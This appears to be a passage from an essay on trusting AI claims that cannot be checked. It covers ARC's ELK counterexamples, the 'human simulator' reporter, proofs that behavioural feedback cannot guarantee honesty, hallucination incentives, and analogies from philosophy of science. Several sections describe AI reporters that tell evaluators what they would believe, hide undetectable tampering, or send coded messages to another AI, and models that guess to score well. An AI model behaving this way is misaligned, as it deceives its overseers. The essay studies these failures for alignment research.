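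### The prize entries

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ideas. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* required a winning entry to survive every counterexample already published. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, the contest drew 197 proposals, and ARC awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. ARC found a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals.

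Sam Marks proposed requiring that small changes in the world produce small changes in the answers. In a hypothetical series of robberies, a thief covers the camera with a screen showing a film of the untouched room. The screen goes up in one second the first time, half a second the second time, and so on. By the tenth robbery it goes up between two frames, so nobody watching can see it go up. A simulator reports nine thefts and then reports that the diamond is safe, although the tenth robbery hardly differs from the ninth.

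It is hard to measure how much the world has changed. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, adding the word "not" greatly changes what it represents even though the stored text is almost the same, and an honest translator's answers would also change sharply.

Many entrants suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers help another AI with some task, such as working out the predictor's internal state. A translator's answers contain information about that state that a simulator's ordinarily lack, but a simulator can send the same information in code. For example, it could use its answers about the far side of the Moon, which nobody in the vault can see, to spell out a message to the other AI. Developers can exclude such plainly irrelevant questions, but the simulator still has some freedom to choose its answer whenever the video doesn't settle it.

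Another group proposed training a series of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors. Translating the first predictor's internal states may be the easiest way to report on it, and extending that translation to each later predictor may be easier than replacing it with a model of a human. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a completely new way of predicting alongside the old one. Training might then produce a reporter that still translates the old part but simulates a human for the new part. This source would be honest about some subjects and not others, and the division would depend on the predictor's internal workings rather than on a distinction people could recognise.

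Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, along with another entrant, proposed compressing the predictor's state so that a reporter could still answer questions about the world but could no longer predict what the human would see. ARC replied that the compression could use a simulation of the human, but was unsure whether anyone could do this with a realistic amount of computing. It agreed that the proposal seems to make dishonest reporting harder.

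Some entrants suggested training a model on labels from a series of better and better judges, marking each label with its judge's quality, and then asking the model what a judge better than any in the series would say. ARC objected that the model might learn how the labels were produced, and behave unpredictably when asked about a judge who could never have produced one.

Harris and colleagues have since tested a similar idea. They trained a small language model to say whether a proposed answer to a one-digit addition was correct, and gave it some reward for accepting wrong answers. Each prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. They then tested the model with a description it had not seen in training, of an evaluator who could not be swayed at all. It wrongly accepted answers at an average rate of 22%, compared with 48% for models trained without the descriptions, although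 three of the nine runs failed to improve. Flawed feedback therefore does not always produce a model that repeats the flaw. But the experimenters could describe the flaw exactly and check every sum, and neither is possible for mistakes that would mislead every available judge.

### A guarantee for the worst case

Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe one coherent situation in which it fails, however unlikely. They fear that a method that works for AI systems of roughly human ability could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. So their counterexamples rest on pessimistic assumptions, for example that the predictor's network is far larger than the human's but has a shorter description. ARC wrote in its announcement of the prizes that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

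These arguments show that nobody has yet ruled out the simulator, but not how often training produces one, so a checker cannot use them to set the prior probability of a simulator at 0.2 or any other figure. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. According to Astral Codex Ten, his co-author Mark Xu put it at about one in three by April 2022.

The view that developers must look beyond behaviour is supported by a proof in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to make it honest. Looking inside a model does not automatically settle the matter either, because an internal variable that seems to mean "the diamond is there" might mean "people will think the diamond is there".

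Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that even a good reporter would keep working. He expects an AI system's abilities to grow suddenly at some point, and its concepts to change so much that a reporter trained on the old ones could no longer interpret the system.

### Errors that the checker shares

In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues mention a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it outputs "banana". They set such cases aside because they expect the ordinary methods that help models generalise to prevent them. Goodman's "grue" has the same structure, with a date after which the rule changes. The human simulator has no such date, and their reason for setting aside the banana reporter does not apply to it.

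The two kinds of failure also produce different errors. Suppose a checker has an opinion on each of a set of uncheckable yes/no questions, and 70% of these opinions are correct.

| Source | Right where the checker's opinion is right | Right where it is wrong | Right overall | Agrees with the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate throughout | 95% | 95% | 95% | 68% |
| Arbitrary on these questions | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
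| Human simulator | 100% | 0% | 70% | 100% |

The simulator is right more often than the arbitrary source, but it is wrong whenever the checker would be mistaken. In the SmartVault, these errors matter more than average accuracy because the system searches for plans that look good to people and may find ones that fool them. If the system proposes ten plans that would remove the diamond without any visible sign, the arbitrary source would warn about five of them on average, while the simulator would warn about none.

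The simulator's agreement also gives a checker no new evidence. If a checker thinks a claim is 70% likely, independent confirmation from an accurate source raises the probability to about 98%, but confirmation from a simulator should leave it at 70%.

The last column of the table suggests a test that does not require knowing the facts. The checker writes down opinions on 20 uncheckable questions before asking the source. A simulator of that checker will agree with all 20. If 70% of the checker's opinions are correct, an accurate source would agree with all 20 only about once in 2,200 times. But the checker cannot measure that percentage on uncheckable questions, and if it were 99%, an accurate source would agree with all 20 about 30% of the time. A simulator that imitates someone better informed than this checker would also sometimes disagree, and could pass the test.

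Christiano and colleagues use the same difference to advise a developer who had to act without a solution. They would train many reporters in different ways and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. If the reporters disagree, the ones that report no tampering are more likely to be simulators, because a simulator would not report a theft that a human could not have noticed. This reasoning fails if training has rewarded any of the reporters for raising alarms or for differing from the others.

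## What the training process can and cannot select for

Facts about how developers made a language model might help decide between "accurate throughout" and "accurate only where checkable". Suppose two maps of a coastline agree at every point that sailors have checked. Surveyors walked the whole coast to make one, while a printer made the other by copying the well-known harbours and inventing the rest. A captain who learns this knows which map to trust on an unvisited stretch, which he could not have learned by checking the harbours. In the earlier example, 200 checks left the odds at 3 to 1 in favour of "accurate throughout". If 19 out of 20 sources produced by a known kind of training were accurate throughout, and the other was accurate only where checkable, the odds would be 19 to 1, and the expected accuracy on uncheckable claims would be 0.93 instead of 0.84.

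Nobody has such a figure for language models. But the main training methods are well known, and they determine which answers can affect a model.

### Which answers affect the weights

A language model's output depends on its *weights*, the billions of numbers it uses to turn one text into another. At each step of training, a program works out how a small change in each weight would affect a score, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that improves it. A question that never contributes to a score has no direct effect on the weights. Training on other questions can still change the model's answer to it, because the same weights produce all the model's answers.

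In *pretraining*, the model predicts the next word in a huge collection of documents. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of one bit and a probability of 25% gives a loss of two. Nobody compares the documents or the predictions with the facts. A sentence affects the weights in the same way whether or not it is true, and whether or not anyone could check it. A biographer's guess about Napoleon's private thoughts counts as much as a statement of the boiling point of water. The model learns from whatever people wrote down, which includes a great deal about matters that nobody can check.

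Developers then fine-tune the model on human judgements. Typically, people compare pairs of answers, the developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and they adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Some of the answers people compare contain claims they cannot check. Someone comparing two explanations of why a company failed, for example, will probably choose the clearer or more confident one. Uncheckable claims therefore affect the weights at this stage, but only through how convincing they are.

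In reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks, a program scores the model's output, for example by running its code against tests or comparing its final answer to a maths problem with a stored solution. Uncheckable questions have no stored solution, so they contribute nothing to this training. Some claims within the graded tasks don't affect the score either. If a model gives the right number but adds a false account of how it got there, a grader that checks only the number will still give full marks.

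### One picture of the world

Pretraining gives one reason to expect a model to be accurate on uncheckable claims as well as checkable ones. A ship's log, a newspaper report and an insurance claim may all describe the same storm. A model that has to predict all three can use less capacity by representing the storm once and reusing that representation. It can then use the same representation to answer a question about the storm that nobody can check. Nothing in training rewards a separate routine for uncheckable questions, which would take up capacity without improving any score.

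*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why pretraining might even favour keeping track of truth as such. False statements tend to occur together. In a collection of news articles, annotators labelled about 2.1% of events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about 0.09% of the time, roughly twice the 0.044% expected if false events were scattered at random. Detecting one falsehood can therefore help a model predict the rest of the text, which is more likely to contain others.

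To study this effect alone, Ravfogel and colleagues trained very small networks on sequences such as "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ, both answers in a sequence were correct, and otherwise both were random. A network that works out from the first answer whether the sequence is truthful can reduce its loss on the second. When there are very many possible answers, the saving is

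H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1−ρ) log₂(1−ρ)

bits. This is one bit if half the sequences are truthful and 0.08 bits if 99% are. The networks first memorised the correct pairs and then, much more slowly, came to represent true and false sequences differently. But "correct" here means the answer that appears most often with a given subject in the training data. The effect could make a model accurate about uncheckable matters that people usually describe correctly. It gives no help with matters that people usually get wrong or never write about.

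Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how far pretraining separates truth from error when both are equally common. Each of 5,000 maths problems appeared in the training text once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A network that reproduced these frequencies would assign the correct solution half the probability. When the errors were random, a network with 86 million weights assigned it 59%, and smaller networks showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on network size. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to the false solutions being slightly shorter.

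A more common test, which compares the correct solution with a single wrong one, would have made the preference for truth look much stronger. If an error can take ten forms, a network that copies frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%. It would therefore choose the correct solution in every comparison, even without a preference for truth. The network with 86 million weights chose the correct solution 87% of the time on this test, and Krestnikov withdrew an earlier argument that relied on such comparisons.

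One false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem, did slightly worse than the correct solution, whose share was 55.6%. In networks of up to 3 billion weights, the correct solution's share fell from 55% to 43% when the network could learn which wrong answer went with which problem. These networks are small by current standards, but the pattern is worrying for claims that cannot be checked. Errors that nobody can correct have time to become part of a consistent story, and pretraining seems to do little to filter them out.

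A stronger version of the favourable argument applies to agents that perform well. Friedl and colleagues draw on a theorem by Richens and Everitt that under certain conditions, an agent that performs close to optimally under a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximately correct model of what causes what. This gives good reason to think that a highly capable system knows about things its developers cannot see. But whether it will report them depends on how the developers score its reports.

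### Errors without a penalty

Training cannot penalise an error that the grader does not notice. Suppose that, on questions whose answers they cannot check, raters approve of 70% of confident answers and 40% of admissions of ignorance. Training will move the model towards confident answers by the same amount whether 90% or 10% of them are true.

Better scoring rules do not solve this problem. Meteorologists have long had rules under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating an honest probability of rain. As Friedl and colleagues point out, such rules take the actual outcome as an input, so someone has to find out whether it rained. For a claim that nobody can check, the scorer has to use somebody's opinion instead.

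The favourable argument relied on training not rewarding a separate routine. It therefore counts against a source that switches between two methods, but not against a human simulator, which applies one rule to all claims. That rule could be "give the answer that will score well", which produces true answers when the grader knows the truth and plausible ones otherwise.

### The weather reporter

Friedl and colleagues proved that behavioural feedback alone cannot guarantee honesty. Their main example is an AI system that reports on the weather. It receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and the developers see the same measurements, so they can score its answers about them. Sunshine affects these measurements but is not itself measured. A system that understands weather could make a good guess about sunshine, but the developers have no observation to check that guess against.

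Friedl and colleagues call an answer *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it gives the value the system considers most probable. A football referee who believes a mistaken linesman and rules accordingly is honest but not truthful. During training, an evaluator forms its own best guess about each question and gives the system one point if its answer matches that guess and zero otherwise. A system that always says what the evaluator would believe is an *evaluation simulator*, a generalization of "human simulator" to evaluators that may not be human. A system is *robustly capable* over a range of situations if it gets the highest possible expected score in all of them.

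Their Theorem 5.1 concerns an evaluator that makes *learnable* mistakes in training, meaning that the system can sometimes tell that the evaluator will probably believe something other than what is most likely true. Suppose the evaluator assumes that every warm, dry day is sunny, but strong winds in that region usually bring haze. On a warm, dry, windy day, the system's best guess is that the sun did not shine, but the evaluator gives the point for saying that it did. Over 100 such days, an honest system scores 0 and a simulator scores 100. Any robustly capable system must therefore be a simulator. Random mistakes don't have this effect, because no system can predict them.

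The proof compares scores only in the situations that the developers used for training. It therefore doesn't rule out a system that copies the evaluator's mistakes in those situations and answers honestly everywhere else, though that would be an odd, grue-like way to generalise. The theorem also applies only to systems that earn every available point. If learnable mistakes affect 1% of the training questions, an honest system loses 1% of the score, and training may stop before it removes that difference. The result is most worrying for long, effective training on questions that the evaluator often gets wrong in the same way.

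Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator is right about every question in training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. An honest system and an evaluation simulator then give the same answers in training, like the two reporters in the SmartVault. If the training method does not favor any one of the systems that are robustly capable in training, it may produce the simulator. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to say whether code is correct. An engineer labels every training example correctly, yet the system may learn to predict the engineer's verdict. The difference appears only on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

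Both theorems assume that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them. They leave out the difficulty of translating between a system's concepts and ours, so honesty could be harder to obtain in practice than they suggest.

### Is training indifferent?

Theorem 5.2 depends mainly on the assumption of indifference. Formally, a training method is indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it may produce either of them, even if not equally often. The theorem would therefore apply to a method that produced an honest system 999 times in 1,000 if the developers could not rule out the other case, though a checker would still have good reason to trust the result. As an example of a method that is not indifferent, Friedl and colleagues describe one that keeps training until the system reaches a certain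 level of capability. This excludes weak systems but not capable simulators.

It matters more to a checker which of the possible systems training tends to produce, and research on neural networks provides some evidence about this. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied functions that take seven binary digits and return one. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set perfectly. A learner that picks one of these at random gets every training input right but does no better than chance on the test. The networks did much better than chance whenever the target function was simple.

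To find out why, Mingard and colleagues set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, which they measured by how far a standard compression method could shorten the list of its outputs. When they weakened this preference by drawing the weights from a wider range, the networks generalised worse. The weakened preference still made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average one, but this was not enough because complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones.

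Other work suggests that the preference is not limited to such small networks. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews one study which found that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learn the shortest program that fits their training data, in a programming language designed to describe such networks. It also reviews a study which found that transformers have trouble learning functions whose output changes with small changes in the input. This would make training less likely to produce a source whose accuracy depended on many small details of wording, but it would do much less to rule out one that responded to a single clear sign that a claim cannot be checked. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping weights small, which developers often do already, acts as a strong preference for functions with short programs.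 Ebtekar and colleagues mention a related theoretical result, but add that it isn't clear whether training in practice minimises the quantity the result concerns.

Training therefore favors accurate answers over arbitrary ones on subjects that have a simple pattern. It is much less clear whether a preference for simplicity favors honesty or simulation, since either program can be the shorter one. Sterkenburg warns that finding a network's bias is only the start of an explanation. We would still need to know which of these two programs is simpler by the network's own measure.

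For fine-tuning, that measure depends on what the model has already learned. Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring how *accessible* a piece of information is by the length of the shortest pointer to it, given what the learner already knows. Someone who has memorised *Hamlet* needs only the words "Text of Hamlet", while someone without access to a copy needs the whole play. A pretrained model has learned a great deal about the world and about what people believe and find persuasive. A small change to its weights may be enough to make it use either body of knowledge. Pretraining thus makes both honest answers and the simulation of human beliefs easier to reach than they would be for an untrained network.

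### Where "arbitrary elsewhere" is nearly literal

Pretraining almost guarantees arbitrary answers to one class of questions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July (or 7 March, if it put the month first), 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in the autumn.

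"Why Language Models Hallucinate" explains models' false statements by comparing the task of producing valid statements with the task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. A model that can do the first can also do the second, by accepting the statements to which it gives a high enough probability. A model that makes errors in sorting will therefore also make errors in producing, at a rate at least about twice as high. A model can learn to sort correct spellings from wrong ones because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so it cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones unless the training text contains it.

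Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens using an idea of Alan Turing's. If someone has caught 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only specimen of their species, the chance that the next one belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how many similar facts do not appear at all, even if the model has learned the ones that appear once.

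For facts without any pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate after pretraining will, with at least 99% probability, be no lower than

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of the N training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, and E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. δ measures how badly *calibrated* the model is. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because correcting systematic overconfidence or underconfidence reduces the model's loss. With 100 million examples, s equal to 20%, 364 wrong answers per question and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 18%. A well-calibrated model can get close to this limit.

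*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which presented an earlier version of this result, considers how the hallucination rate would vary by subject. If half of all online posts about certain everyday events appeared only once, a calibrated model would invent about half of its statements about them. Article titles tend to recur, so calibration does not require a model to invent them.

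A model's accuracy on a fact depends on how often people write about it, not on whether it can be checked, though a checker could easily confuse the two. Countless documents mention country capitals, so they are easy to check and models rarely get them wrong. A private person's birthday may appear in one obituary or nowhere. A model can score very well on facts from an encyclopedia, and the tester will still learn little about its accuracy on such birthdays. The earlier example assumed that a source with arbitrary answers would be right half of the time, but a random date is right only once in 365.

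Later training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but many tests reward guessing. Under the usual scoring, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit.

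*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy. Developers who use accuracy scores to choose between versions of a model will keep the one that guesses.

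*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also reports an experiment with four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered every question twice and withheld its answer if the two disagreed, to catch answers that it picks afresh each time. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also lowered the usual accuracy score, in Gemini 3 Pro's case from 0.71 to 0.61. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, stated in the question, the method raised all four models' scores, including Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55. With stated penalties of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by never answering.

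OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that these errors are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. A penalty of t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t, so a penalty of three points corresponds to 75%. But graders can apply the penalty only if they know which answers are wrong. A model that has learned from checkable questions when to say "I don't know" may or may not be as good at recognising what it doesn't know on questions that can't be checked. Such training could replace many arbitrary answers with abstentions. It does much less to correct a false belief that the model shares with its graders, because the model may be confident in the belief and the graders won't penalise it.

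### What we know about training came from checkable answers

The appeal to training was supposed to decide between hypotheses that fit the checked answers equally well, and it partly succeeds. We can establish from the program and its logs which answers a grader scored, without asking the model anything. From this we can learn what training could have responded to, but not how the model will answer other questions. That depends on the model's inductive bias, and researchers have learned about inductive biases from questions whose answers they knew. In the experiment by Mingard and colleagues, the 64 test inputs were new to the networks, but the experimenters knew the correct outputs. The results therefore fit "networks generalise well from simple data" and "networks generalise well from simple data where someone has the answers" equally well.

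Ebtekar and colleagues prove a general version of this point by applying their argument about counting functions to whole learning problems. However many problems someone has solved, past success cannot show by itself which inductive bias will suit the next one. Selection can strengthen a helpful bias only if one is already present. They illustrate this with a population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule for turning one number into another. Every day a number comes up, and only the creatures whose rule returns that same number survive. If every possible rule was equally common at the start, the survivors of the first few days will do no better than chance on the next new number. If simple rules were more common at the start, many more of those survivors will survive the next new number too.

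The same regress threatens conclusions that hardly anyone doubts. Geologists date ancient rocks using rates of radioactive decay that physicists measured in the past century or so, and nobody can go back to measure earlier rates. But we know of nothing in radioactive decay that responds to whether a physicist is measuring it, whereas training changes a model in response to graders. A checker therefore has a specific reason to worry about trained models, in addition to the general problem of induction.

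Following the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, Ebtekar and colleagues respond to the regress by arguing only that no method available to us would do much better than induction, not that induction must succeed. They prove that an ideal learner with unlimited computing time, which favours programs that are short given everything it already has access to, can lose badly only to a predictor that contains extra information about the data. Since nobody can create such information from nothing, no predictor within our reach has a large advantage. However, like the convergence theorem for Solomonoff's prior, this guarantee is limited to a learner that is given the right answer after each prediction. It gives a checker no reason to choose between "accurate throughout" and "accurate only where checkable".

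Goodman would have rejected the demand that starts the regress, since he thought that rules and inferences need only agree with each other. We amend a rule when it leads to an inference we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference when it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. This is a reasonable account of how people improved their methods in subjects where they discover their mistakes. No one will ever discover a mistake that comes from a rule for believing uncheckable claims, so we can correct such a rule only by checking whether it fits our other rules.

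Those other rules support different conclusions. Most people accept that a process will not produce a difference between two groups of things if nothing in it responds to what distinguishes them. This supports expecting a pretrained model to be as accurate on uncheckable claims as on checkable ones, provided that people wrote about both equally well. Most people also accept that someone who earns rewards by convincing others will learn to convince them. This supports caution about a model fine-tuned on human judgements. Two communities could weigh these rules differently, so that one trusts the same models the other distrusts, and each could still bring its rules and its particular judgements into complete agreement.

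Reliabilists, by contrast, hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually leads to true beliefs, whether or not the believer can prove that the process is reliable. The philosopher Alvin Goldman developed this view in the 1970s. A child can know that there is a dog in the garden without knowing how eyes work. If training does produce sources that are accurate throughout, people who trust them on uncheckable questions are justified, and the regress never starts.

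Two people could read the same description of how developers trained their models and believe the answers equally firmly, although one has an honest model and the other a simulator. A reliabilist may count only the first person as justified, but neither can tell which model they have. Reliabilism also faces a well-known difficulty in deciding which process to assess. "Believing a trained model", "believing a model that raters liked" and "believing a model about things nobody can check" may all describe the same act, yet differ greatly in how often they lead to the truth. We can estimate the reliability of the first two from claims that people have checked. For the third, which we would most like to know about, we have only the claims that were once uncheckable and have since become checkable.

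## Believing a source only where it can be checked

Someone unconvinced by any of these grounds for projecting accuracy can still use a source. They can believe its checkable claims, where random sampling supports doing so, and suspend judgement about the rest.

### The case for abstaining

Suspending judgement is different from believing that the source is accurate only where it can be checked. Someone who believes this would give an uncheckable yes/no answer a 50% chance of being right. Someone who suspends judgement refuses to set any odds between the two hypotheses, so they have no opinion on where the chance lies between 50% and the 95% in the earlier example.

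The main attraction of this position is that it keeps every conclusion the checks support. Trusting the source on claims that cannot be checked requires a premise that the checks did not establish, such as that networks generalise in the same way whether or not anyone knows the answers. No such premise is needed to draw conclusions about checkable claims that have not been checked, provided the checked ones were sampled at random.

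Abstaining also avoids the worst losses. Suppose that acting on a true answer gains £1,000 and acting on a false one loses £3,000. Over 1,000 uncheckable answers, a source that is right 95% of the time would earn its user £800,000, and one that is right half of the time would cost its user £1 million. Someone who ignores all the answers gains and loses nothing. Acting on them is the better bet for anyone who gives "accurate throughout" more than a 56% chance against its rival, but the abstainer doubts that anybody has grounds for such a figure. Ignoring an answer can also do harm, as when a patient ignores a correct diagnosis and gets worse.

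### Accepting a theory without believing it

Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) develops a similar position for scientific theories. His *constructive empiricism* holds that science aims at theories that are *empirically adequate*, meaning right about everything observable, and that a scientist who accepts a theory needs to believe only that it is empirically adequate. A physicist can design experiments and explain their results in terms of electrons while staying agnostic about whether electrons exist. Van Fraassen counts a thing as observable if people could, in the right circumstances, perceive it without instruments. Jupiter's moons qualify, because an astronaut near them would see them, but single-celled paramecia do not.

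In *Constructive Empiricism Now*, van Fraassen (2001) defends this position with the example of a tree reflected in water. We can look at both the tree and its reflection, so we can see that one is a picture of the other. With a microscope we have only the image. We may suppose that it is a picture of a paramecium, as the reflection is of the tree, but we cannot check by looking. Some images that everyone can see and photograph, such as rainbows, are not pictures of any object.

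An abstainer can say the same about a source. We have the facts to compare with its checked claims, but not with its uncheckable ones.

However, van Fraassen holds only that agnosticism about paramecia is permissible, not required, which is a weaker conclusion than the abstainer might want. In his view, how far we go beyond our evidence is partly up to us. His example is the French mathematician Poisson, who believed that light consists of particles until an experiment went against him. Van Fraassen thinks Poisson was not irrational to believe this on the earlier evidence, and would not have been irrational to stay agnostic either.

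The abstainer's main argument also differs from van Fraassen's. It is that the record fits two hypotheses equally well, so we should believe neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* advises constructive empiricists against this argument, partly because of an objection by the philosopher Gideon Rosen. Rosen notes that all our evidence fits "this theory is right about everything observable" and "this theory is right about everything observed so far" equally well. If a tie in the evidence rules out belief, it rules out believing the first claim, that the theory is empirically adequate.

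### A line that moves

Most uncheckable claims are about observable things, unlike claims about electrons. Nobody can check the date of a baptism whose register burned in 1791, but a baptism is an observable event. A constructive empiricist who accepts a theory believes what it implies about such events. So the two positions are similar in form, but they draw the line between what to believe and what not to believe in very different places.

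The line between checkable and uncheckable claims also moves more often than the line between the observable and the unobservable. Dellsén explains in *Expanding the Empirical Realm* that what counts as observable is relative to a community, so it changes if the community admits members with better senses or if its members improve their own. This rarely happens, whereas more claims become checkable whenever an archive opens or someone learns a language. Van Fraassen says that he does not much mind where people draw his line, provided that they draw one, and a vague or shifting boundary can still be a real one. But if the boundary shifts, someone who withholds belief about whatever lies beyond it has to follow some odd rules.

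Suppose an archive will unseal a politician's letters on 1 January. On 31 December, the abstainer suspends judgement on a source's claims about their contents. A day later the claims can be checked, so the abstainer believes them, although nobody has checked them yet and nothing about the source has changed.

The abstainer can avoid this by relying on samples alone. No one has drawn a sample from a set of claims that included those about the letters, so belief has to wait until someone does. But the same is true of the source's answers to next week's checkable questions, and after a thousand correct answers about geography, hardly anyone would wait for a new audit before believing the next one. An abstainer who trusts next week's answers because nothing relevant in the source has changed is relying on a premise that sampling didn't supply, and that premise may support uncheckable claims too.

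Dellsén discusses *manifestationalism*, Peter Railton's name for a counterpart of the strictest position. It holds that science aims only at theories that are right about what people have actually observed. Rosen objected with the case of an archaeologist whose theory fits every Etruscan urn found so far and who has sole control of the last unexplored site. If she wants her theory to succeed by this standard, she should destroy the site. Someone who valued a source only for its unblemished record would have the same motive to burn an archive. An abstainer need not value a source that way, and can want to learn as much as possible while believing little in the meantime.

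### Galileo's telescope

In January 1610 Galileo saw four points of light near Jupiter through his telescope and concluded that they were moons. Anyone could check what the telescope showed of a distant building by walking up to the building, but nobody could check what it showed of Jupiter that way.

Philip Kitcher argued in *Real Realism* (2001) that Galileo overcame this difficulty in a way that also answers van Fraassen. According to Magnus's *Success, Truth, and the Galilean Strategy* (2003), Kitcher reasons that a method gives correct answers up to and along the vague boundary of what we can check without it, and that the current reasons for thinking this boundary affects its reliability are mistaken. Kitcher concludes that we should trust the method beyond the boundary too.

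Galileo could test his telescope at the limit of what the naked eye could check because eyesight varies. People with ordinary sight could use it to see details that only sharp-eyed people saw without it, both on the ground and in some objects in the sky. He also recorded changes in the heavens to challenge the ancient doctrine that they never change, which was the main reason for treating the sky differently. If he was right, doubting the telescope's view of Jupiter made no more sense than doubting that it would work in London because it had been tested only in Venice.

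Many of Galileo's contemporaries were not persuaded. In April 1610 he demonstrated the telescope in Bologna to the astronomer Antonio Magini and his assistant Martin Horky. According to Museo Galileo's *Martin Horky*, both maintained that Jupiter's moons were an optical illusion. Horky wrote to the astronomer Johannes Kepler that the telescope worked wonderfully on earthly things but deceived people about the sky, making some single stars look double. Wootton's *Galileo's telescopes* reports that Cesare Cremonini, a friend of Galileo's and the best-paid academic in Italy, refused to look. In a letter to Kepler that August, which Famous Trials' *August 19, 1610* reproduces, Galileo complained that many people in five cities had seen the moons and remained undecided.

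Horky thought the telescope was accurate only where it could be checked, and he had two reasons. Most scholars of his time believed that the heavens were physically different in kind from the earth. He had also seen the telescope make an error there, when it showed a single star as two.

Kitcher adds that Galileo gave out telescopes, and that the observations made with them grew more consistent. But according to *Replication or Monopoly?*, Galileo kept powerful telescopes and the details of their construction from astronomers who might have competed with him. Confirmation still did not depend on him alone. Kepler saw the moons with a borrowed telescope at the end of that summer, and Jesuit astronomers in Rome had seen them by the end of the year.

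### What carried the inference

Magnus thinks that the two premises are not enough, because an empiricist can fairly ask why the absence of a reason for doubt should count as a reason for belief. Magnus therefore adds a third premise, that we have some significant positive reason to expect a method's success to extend to what we cannot check. Even the comparison of London with Venice relied on such a reason. People believed that telescopes worked in London because travellers had found that light behaved the same way everywhere, not merely because they could think of no reason for doubt.

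For instruments, Magnus finds the positive reason in the fact that a microscope is the same material object, and the user operates it in the same way, whether someone is looking at the date on a penny or at a paramecium. We can add that a telescope's lenses bend light from a tower and light from Jupiter in the same way. Jupiter's moons provided further evidence because they changed position from night to night but stayed close to the planet, while a flaw in the glass should have put similar spots beside other bright objects.

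Kitcher wanted to use the strategy to support a much larger conclusion, that successful scientific theories are true or nearly so. He argued that success, at least at demanding and precise tasks, is correlated with truth wherever we can later find out whether a theory was true. Magnus accepts the strategy for telescopes and microscopes but not for this inference. Theories don't share a physical makeup as those instruments do, so we need some other reason to think that what holds for theories about observable things holds for the rest. Suárez (2009), in *Scientific Realism, the Galilean Strategy, and Representation*, also accepts the strategy only in support of a more modest realism than Kitcher's.

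Galileo's view of Saturn suggests why modesty is sensible. In 1610 he reported that it was three bodies in a row, and Christiaan Huygens did not explain the appearance as a ring until the 1650s. The telescope correctly showed that something was there, but the detail was too fine for it. It would have failed in the same way on a small enough detail of a distant tower. Its accuracy depended on how fine the detail was, rather than on the difference between earth and sky that worried its critics.

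### Whether a language model is like a telescope

A checker can use Galileo's method at the limit of what they can check themselves. Someone who can't judge a model's answers about contract law can ask a lawyer to judge them, just as people with ordinary sight relied on their sharp-eyed friends. This extends the limit to what the best-informed people can check, but no further.

Magnus describes how scientists could extend their trust again. Once they trust optical microscopes, they can use them to test electron microscopes on details that both can show, and then trust electron microscopes on smaller details. We could try to use one trusted language model to test the next. But the philosopher Ian Hacking, whose examples Magnus uses, found agreement between microscopes convincing because they relied on unrelated physical processes. Language models learn from much of the same text, so two of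 them may agree because they learned the same mistake.

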